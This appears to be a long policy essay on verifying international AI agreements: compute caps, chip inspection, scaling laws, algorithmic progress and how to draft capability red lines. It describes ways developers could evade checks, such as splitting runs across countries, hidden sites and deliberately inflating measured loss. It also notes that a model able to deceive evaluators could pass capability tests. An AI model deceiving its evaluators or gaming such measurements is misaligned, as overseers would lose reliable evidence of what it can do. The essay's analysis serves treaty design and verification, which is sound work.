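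Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers to customers, which are small, but can't carry weight changes quickly enough for efficient training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This would work well for a high cap, but a single group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The limit also wouldn't constrain hidden sites, whose owners could install fast connections throughout.

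Developers can also split a run across countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they could avoid some hardware checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. Inspectors would then have to combine chip-hour records from several companies and countries to discover that they belonged to one run. If only the United States and China signed an agreement, they would need help from every other state with enough chips to host a significant part of a run.

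### Checking how a company divides its compute

Some recent proposals would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying training runs isn't enough if research continues, because better algorithms would accumulate and capabilities could jump once the runs were allowed again. He favours a cap on research compute, for example 10%.

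Other plans would need similar checks. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. In August 2026, the think tank IFP proposed incentives to move resources out of automated AI research if that research crossed a risk threshold. Under either plan, someone would have to verify that companies had actually switched their chips to the new use.

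*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use. The company would log each workload's chip-hours, owner, chip type and time. For research, the log would also include the code and datasets, and any other jobs and AI agents the work had started. For customer use, it would record whether the outputs fed back into training.

The company would then measure its chips' compute in a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort its projects into capabilities work and other work. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as other work. An outside auditor would verify the report. In one pair of examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a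 company's compute without restrictions and 20% with them.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They project that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This depends on auditors knowing about all the compute a company uses, including any it rents or obtains through partners. Auditors would also need to distinguish capabilities research from everything else, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard. The remaining risks they name are deception by executives and conspiracies that executives don't know about.

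If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it would be good enough for a limit on the share spent on research, since an auditor could tell a company that spends 20% on research from one that spends 66%. But it would be far too much for a cap on training runs. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 48 days and 10^24 in under 12 hours.

The estimate also can't simply be applied to an international agreement. Dean and Larsen want companies to be legally liable for misreporting, perhaps by having them include the figures in their financial disclosures. That threat can deter a company that fears its own government. But in the cases Baker and colleagues consider, the government may be organising the deception, with help from chip designers and cloud providers.

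### What inspection gives away

Daley (2026) objects in *Proving the Negative* that closer inspection also allows better spying. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. To check a run, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which data centres do military work.

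Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government fear espionage more. Better AI worsens the problem because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data inspectors collected years earlier.

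Engineers have several ways to reduce what inspectors learn. In confidential computing, both sides approve a program, and a chip runs it on data they keep private from each other and outputs only the agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot with Anthropic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says it probably isn't secure against all the methods available to states. The board also suggests sealed meters that record only energy use and the volume of communication. These reveal less information but provide weaker evidence of compliance.

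The parties could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors control the computers, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. The country could bring in its model and perhaps let out only a "pass" or "fail". This seems the best arrangement for re-running declared work, although each side would still have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment.

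Daley accepts that cryptographic tools help, but warns that even a series of pass-or-fail results can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. He therefore wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Cryptography can limit what one test reveals, but governments still have to decide how much leaked information and how much doubt about compliance they can tolerate.

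How much secret information a site must reveal also depends on the cap. A site with 5,000 H100s would take about 16 years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP on its own, so inspectors could often settle for counting its chips and checking its outside connections. The same site would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six days, so inspectors would have to know in detail what it was doing. Chip counts and locations are much less sensitive than model weights and code. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

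Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to test inspection methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. They would measure what each method detects, how much confidential information it reveals and how quickly it gives warning. Inspectors need the warning early enough to stop a forbidden training run before the model is finished.

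## How well does training compute track dangerous capability, and for how long?

A compute cap would achieve little, even with perfect inspection, if models below it were as dangerous as models above it. Among models developed with similar methods at about the same time, training compute is a fairly good guide to general capability. It is a weaker guide to any particular dangerous ability, and it goes out of date as methods improve.

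### Why more compute usually makes a stronger model

During pre-training, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts the tokens that actually follow, so a lower loss is better. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably when developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. A simple version of the scaling law is:

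L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find k and a by fitting the formula to past training runs. If a is 0.15, roughly the value implied by DeepMind's "Chinchilla" experiments of 2022, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E.

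Small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. He gives them as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Reversing the logarithm gives the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token.

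| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New ability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The largest training runs have often produced the strongest models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times as much, and GPT-4 was far more capable. OpenAI's losses have also fallen steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute.

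MIRI's objection that scaling laws predict loss and not abilities still applies. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

A specialised model trained only on biological data can be dangerous without being generally capable. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore required reporting above 10^26 FLOP for most models, but above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty with a single FLOP limit would either miss some biological models or restrict a great many harmless general ones.

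### Abilities that a FLOP total misses

Post-training has weakened the link between compute and ability. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models with the acceleration it found in three of four measures of AI capability.

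The shift to post-training wouldn't by itself defeat a treaty cap that counted all training compute. But total compute can also fall while ability rises. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model instead of pre-training a larger one. A cap set between the two totals would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute.

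A cap on training compute does not cover extra compute used at inference. OpenAI notes that reasoning in steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Repeated attempts can help too. The example model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem in an attempt of a million tokens, and that a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is over 99%. Together they take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about two millionths of the compute used to train the model.

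The gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller in practice, because a model's attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and many tasks lack a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Cyberattacks often have one, since the attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

Developers can also use large models to make smaller ones more capable. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but not released it. Anthropic reportedly used it instead to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's outputs. The motive seems to have been cost. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. The European Commission's rules leave out a parent model's training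 compute, so Sonnet's total would understate the compute behind its abilities, even though nobody was trying to evade a limit.

### Hooker's critique, two years later

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, brought many of these objections together in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from Abu Dhabi released a few months earlier. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

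Since then, the evidence has mostly supported her on post-training and inference. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after her paper, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a clearer exception than any she had available. But scale still matters despite her examples, given what OpenAI has said about its gains in 2026.

Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Both suit a trigger, because a regulator can revise a reporting rule without banning anything. Under a cap, developers need a limit they can rely on before they commit to an expensive training run.

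### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In late 2026, the link between compute and capability became an issue in American politics. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for federal safety rules. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said the rules would apply to developers of much less capable systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, so the rules might protect them from smaller competitors.

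Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports the same claim from Anthropic in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) and adds that these models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

Both figures could be right, since Anthropic was describing most of its own models and Sacks was describing leading models in general. In that case, companies are building models near the frontier with very different amounts of compute. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers could then miss some of the most capable models.

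If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a "frontier model" in Senate Bill 53. The EU would also not presume that these models pose systemic risk if the European Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advise. The two treaty proposals with a cap of 10^27 would have allowed all of these models, though Anthropic would have needed a licence for any above 10^25.

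Sacks's point about cost is weaker for very small developers. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, as MIRI's figures suggest, one of 10^25 FLOP costs about ten million. A startup might well spend that much, but a developer working alone would not. The burden also depends on what developers above the threshold must do, which could range from submitting a short notification to undergoing months of outside testing.

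In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared a draft bill with a small number of congressional offices before a version reached the press. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court, with the backing of an independent evaluator's assessment, to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The case for blocking a model would then depend on its abilities rather than its FLOP total.

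No outsider has publicly confirmed Anthropic's compute totals. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities, saw internal data on the company's training compute between August and October 2026. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, says Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgment, even though Anthropic invited the review. A rival government would hardly accept a treaty on those terms.

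### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress has the same effect as extra compute. If developers learn to reach a given loss with a third of the FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP does what used to take 3 × 10^25. Researchers call the larger figure the run's *effective compute*. A fixed cap limits actual compute, so the effective compute possible under the cap rises as algorithms improve.

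Estimates of the speed vary widely:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues (2025), gave about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50.
- A MIRI team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave 16-fold to 60-fold.

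The results differ partly because the researchers measured different kinds of performance. The 2024 study used more than 200 measurements of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it covers pre-training and leaves out most of what developers have since learned about post-training. The 2025 study combined scores from many benchmarks, which do reflect post-training.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are included. A trend fitted to all models describes typical progress, while a *catch-up* estimate measures the least compute anyone needs to match an ability that some model already has. Catch-up estimates therefore follow the most efficient models, which may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Falcon and Llama show how much selection can change the estimate. The fivefold saving between them in about seven months works out at roughly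 15-fold a year, but Hooker chose the pair because it was striking.

The range of 1 to 50 also reflects poor data. Leading companies rarely publish their FLOP totals, so researchers often estimate the compute as well as the trend. A value of 1 would mean no algorithmic progress at all, which seems very unlikely given the other evidence.

The right rate for a cap depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they want to keep an existing ability from spreading, the catch-up rate is the better guide, especially if developers are still allowed to use existing models as teachers. If they want to prevent an ability that no model has yet, a slower rate is probably more accurate, because developers have no model to copy. Catch-up might also slow down under a cap that stopped developers from producing stronger teachers.

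These estimates describe the past, and progress may have sped up since. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's study of Anthropic put the recent rate of capability gains at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The doubling METR found doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress, because extra compute also adds to capability. But if the pace of algorithmic progress itself doubled, a threefold yearly saving in compute would become ninefold.

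Progress can also be uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Researchers disagree about the cause. thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once to compute it hadn't been able to use well. On that reading, most of the sudden improvement came from ordinary human work that had been delayed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement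 came from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show this.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

If an ability today requires m times the compute the cap allows, and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the ability fits under the cap after ln(m) / ln(g) years. The table gives this time in months.

| Compute needed today | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
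|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the cap | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times the cap | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 times the cap | 50 | 31 | 20 | 13 |

The first row describes DeepSeek-R1 under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. The second could describe a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, under a cap of 10^25. Even at the slowest rate, that cap would keep the ability out of reach for only about two years.

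Each time drafters lower the cap tenfold, they gain the same number of months, so raising the margin from tenfold to a hundredfold adds only 7 to 25 months. The lower cap also bans ten times as much and is harder to police.

Part of that time would pass before the agreement starts, which MIRI expects to take one to two years. Over 18 months, the compute requirement would fall about fivefold at the slowest rate in the table and 465-fold at the fastest. A cap that looked cautious when negotiators chose it could therefore be useless by the time inspections began.

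The calculation assumes that researchers keep improving methods at the same speed and that the compute needed for each ability falls at the same rate. A cap might slow research by ruling out large experiments, and some abilities may need a large model however good the methods become. Nobody knows which abilities those are, so a treaty shouldn't rely on them.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The parties could agree from the start to lower the cap every year. If they began at 10^26 FLOP and expected sixfold yearly progress, the cap would be 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Developers would know the figures in advance and inspectors could prepare for them.

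A schedule works only if the parties estimate the rate correctly. If the true rate were 16-fold, effective compute under this cap would still grow about sevenfold in two years. If it were threefold, the effective compute allowed would halve each year, and developers would no longer be allowed to train models that everyone had considered safe.

The parties could correct the schedule through regular reviews, but if each reduction needs a fresh agreement, any major party can keep the cap too high by refusing. It would be safer to let reductions take effect automatically unless the parties agree to suspend them. Negotiators may find that harder to accept, because it commits their governments to restrictions whose burden they can't yet estimate.

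The schedule eventually lowers the cap too far for inspectors to enforce it reliably, because small sites are hard to find. If the cap is cut to a sixth each year, then after about 15 months a violator could exceed it with a tenth of the chips it needed at the start.

### Tying the cap to the frontier

Regulators could instead link a threshold to the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues advise something close to this, focusing the EU trigger on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Such a threshold rises as companies train larger models, which keeps smaller developers from facing duties meant for the leading ones.

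A cap can't follow the frontier in the same way, because it determines the frontier. If the parties set the cap at half the largest recent training run, the largest lawful run next year will be half the size, and the formula will then halve the cap again. If they set it at twice the largest run, developers can double their compute at every revision. If they set it equal to the largest run, the cap stays the same while improved methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

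The parties could avoid this by fixing a level of ability instead. Each year, a technical body would measure how much compute the best known methods need to match a chosen reference model, and would set the cap below that amount. The cap would then depend on a measurement rather than a guess about the future, but the body would only know about methods that developers had published or disclosed. A company with a secret improvement could train a more capable model than the parties intended. The body would also have to develop very efficient training methods itself and keep them from leaking.

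In OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki suggests common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, with no conversion into FLOP. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better algorithm wouldn't loosen such a limit, because perplexity already reflects any improvement in pre-training. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a much better basis than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater compute efficiency.

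A loss limit falls between a compute limit and a capability limit. Inspectors would measure the model itself, but only how well it predicts text, which isn't dangerous on its own. They could check the loss repeatedly during training and stop the run as it approached the limit, an advantage over tests that work only on a finished model.

Companies could make their losses comparable, at least in part. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private dataset and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because both companies tokenize text the same way. For other companies, Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text, but they would also need a shared dataset.

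A more serious gap is that loss doesn't capture gains from post-training. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but emphasises that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit could fail at its main purpose even if every developer complied.

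A developer could also make a model's loss look worse than it should. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this crude trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve the standard over time.

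### Restricting research on algorithms

Lowering the cap or limiting the loss doesn't stop research, so unused improvements can build up until someone applies them all at once. Researchers call this stock of improvements an *overhang*, and Lifland raised the problem in arguing for a cap on research compute. Suppose the parties start with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and lower it sixfold each year. After two years, a violator who used the original 10^25 FLOP could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP today. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete that 10^25 FLOP run in 290 days. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's rapid progress in 2026 was a milder example of the same effect, without a treaty.

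Larsen and colleagues add that others could steal or leak the unused methods, so a company that obeyed the limit might speed up one that didn't. They would therefore restrict pre-training research along with large training runs. But they don't consider overhang a decisive objection to a limit. Delay gives people time to prepare, and the later acceleration does net harm only if it outweighs that benefit. The parties might also keep the limit in place or lift it gradually.

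MIRI's proposed rule goes further, limiting monitored training runs to algorithms that predate the agreement. Inspectors who re-run part of a training job already need its code, so they could check that code against a list of permitted methods. Developers would have to reveal much more about their methods than under a simple FLOP count, and inspectors would have to decide when a bug fix or new data filter counts as a new algorithm.

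This rule covers the use of new methods in large runs, but researchers can search for new methods on very little hardware. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities, can do that in just over five hours at 40% utilisation. In a year, they could run almost 1,700 such experiments without crossing any monitoring threshold.

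Methods that work in small models often work less well in large ones, so researchers would still want to test their best ideas at scale. A ban would make those tests risky and would probably slow progress, even if much small research continued. It would also discourage open publication, which now spreads new methods quickly between companies and countries. A government running a secret programme would suffer less, because it could collect ideas from around the world while publishing none of its own.

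AI systems that do AI research could make algorithmic progress harder to control. OpenAI says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. Inspectors would then need to know what the AI systems in a data centre were working on, since the same chips could be serving customers or searching for better algorithms. Limiting the share of compute used for research would help, but a few thousand chips running capable AI researchers might still discover enough to make the cap on training compute obsolete.

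## How would an agreement define a forbidden capability?

Unlike a FLOP cap, a ban on a dangerous ability doesn't loosen when developers need less compute to train a model with that ability. But its drafters have to describe the ability precisely enough that two rival governments testing the same model would reach the same verdict. A ban on "models that can carry out cyberattacks" wouldn't meet that standard, because nearly any model that can program can help with a simple attack on a badly protected computer.

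AI companies have the most practice at writing such descriptions. Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in their safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They are more closely linked to harm than compute thresholds, and developers find capabilities easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

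### A sample clause

This clause would ban one ability. Its numbers are invented.

> No party may allow anyone to develop or keep a model that can take full control of a computer on the agreed list of well-defended systems when a user without security training gives it only that goal and ordinary commercial software. A model has this ability if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts, each using no more than $1,000 of computation, after testers have removed its refusals and improved it using up to 1% of its training compute. If the results are unclear, a joint technical panel decides within 30 days, and the developer may not use or train the model until it does.

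A tester can observe whether a model completes this task. A ban on "attacks that seriously damage critical infrastructure" would come closer to what people fear, but nobody could test for that on a working power grid. Testers would need a replica, and the parties would argue about whether it was as well defended as the real grid. The list of systems also goes out of date as software makers repair flaws. A model that once broke into everything on the list may fail against the newer versions, so the parties would have to decide whether to keep banning it.

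If the clause assumed an expert user instead of a novice, it would cover many more models, because an expert can help the model past the steps it fails. But an expert might also break in without the model, so the drafters would have to specify a baseline for what the user could do with other tools. If the baseline is whatever tools are available at the time, each new model may be only slightly better than the last, and a long series of small improvements would never break the rule. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this.

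The 1% allowance for elicitation comes to about 10^23 FLOP for the earlier example model, the same as MIRI's proposed limit on post-training. If testers couldn't train the model at all, its owner could keep it just below the capability limit and add the missing skill after the inspection. But with unlimited training, testers could turn almost any model into a different one that fails. A sensible allowance would match the amount of training the owner could do later without inspectors noticing.

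The success rate matters less to an attacker than the average cost of a successful attack. If each attempt costs $1,000, a success costs $10,000 on average at a 10% success rate and $100,000 at 1%. A government or a large criminal group can easily afford either. Drafters could therefore base the limit on cost per success, although the success rate still matters for closely watched systems, where failed attempts may alert the defenders. A lower limit on the success rate also requires more testing. If attempts are independent, 29 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, but the same confidence that it is below 1% requires 299.

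If a panel needed a unanimous vote to decide doubtful cases, each side could protect its own models. Whether the developer can use the model while the panel decides matters almost as much. If it can, it gains from delay. The sample clause forbids such use, so a rival could halt the developer's best model for a month merely by raising a plausible doubt.

### What companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on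 hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and until May 2026 it covered help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the new definition requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

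| Threshold | Task | User or baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Not specified | None |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks | No human help, or only a high-level goal | None |
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Create a known threat | Novice with a basic technical background, compared with tools from 2021 | None |
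| Anthropic CB-1 | Make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and deploy it | People with basic technical training | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Develop a novel weapon from start to finish | Model replaces world-leading specialists | None |

None of these definitions includes a success rate, and words such as "significantly", "many" and "hardened" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, called the High cyber level vague and the Critical level extremely high. The critic was right about the vagueness, but less than 17 months after publishing that version of the framework, OpenAI decided that a model had reached the Critical level.

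OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that decision and shows how much judgment it took. The model, Astra, scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts also saw it break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. But two kinds of target are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI could weigh the evidence as a whole because it was applying its own policy, but a government whose model faced a ban would contest the definition's wording.

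A model crosses Anthropic's numerical threshold for AI research if AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take the original wording to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. It specified the first meaning in April 2026.

AI can speed up researchers' work much more than it speeds up overall progress. Suppose the rate of progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, and is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI doubles researchers' output while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only 41%. Researchers' output would have to quadruple for the rate of progress to double.

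OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is stricter in one respect, because its models would have to improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and gives a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as a leading one.

Inspectors couldn't test either speed by examining a model, because the result also depends on the company's staff and chips. They would have to measure the company's progress after the fact, and even that might not show whether it had crossed the limit. METR estimated Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, using a different baseline from Anthropic's threshold. If a panel had to apply a twofold limit to a range like that, it could defend ruling either way.

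### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement proposing five red lines. Under the statement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or unduly increase its own power. The fifth red line prohibits systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four.

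The Beijing cyber line resembles the sample clause, but it doesn't specify how large a loss is serious, how well the victim must have defended itself or how often the attack must work. The line on power-seeking restricts a system's behavior rather than its capabilities, so inspectors could find no power-seeking in a test and still see it later. The deception line is probably the hardest to enforce, because a model that crossed it could use deception to pass the test.

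The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures backed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The text left the choice of lines to governments, though the organisers gave examples, including systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation. Leaving the choice open made the call easier to sign but left negotiators to do nearly all the drafting.

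Chinese official guidance now lists some of the same dangers. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which isn't binding, includes self-improvement, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. China and the United States could therefore probably agree on a list of dangers well before agreeing on how much of each to forbid.

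### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs of danger. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its advanced cyber abilities.

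Companies have come to use this standard because it is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a hundred failures may only show that the testers used the wrong prompts. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those judgments alone.

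It is reasonable to act on uncertain evidence when a capability is a trigger, as in the "if-then" commitments that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes, because a false alarm does fairly little harm. OpenAI's framework sounds more like a ban, since it requires the company to halt development at the Critical level. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company could still release a model that it considered Critical.

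Under a treaty that forbids the capability, Astra's legal status between 7 August and 1 September would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that its model lacks the capability, Astra would become illegal on 7 August. If the accuser has to prove that the model has it, OpenAI could lawfully keep training and using Astra until 1 September, and a less forthcoming developer could avoid running the decisive test.

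The first rule could also ban far more than the drafters intended. Suppose a treaty forbids five capabilities, and testers have a 20% chance of being unable to rule out each one in a new model. If those chances are independent, the model has a 67% chance of failing on at least one. As models' general ability rises, testers find it harder to rule out each capability, until the treaty in effect bans advanced AI. MIRI would welcome such a ban, but most governments would want to decide on it openly.

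A temporary hold seems the best compromise. When testers can't rule out a forbidden ability, the developer would seal the weights and stop work on the model while a panel investigates. The panel would need a deadline, and the treaty would have to state which side wins if doubt remains at that point. I expect negotiators would put the burden of proof on the developer for an ability that could kill millions of people, but they may not for one that mainly causes financial losses.

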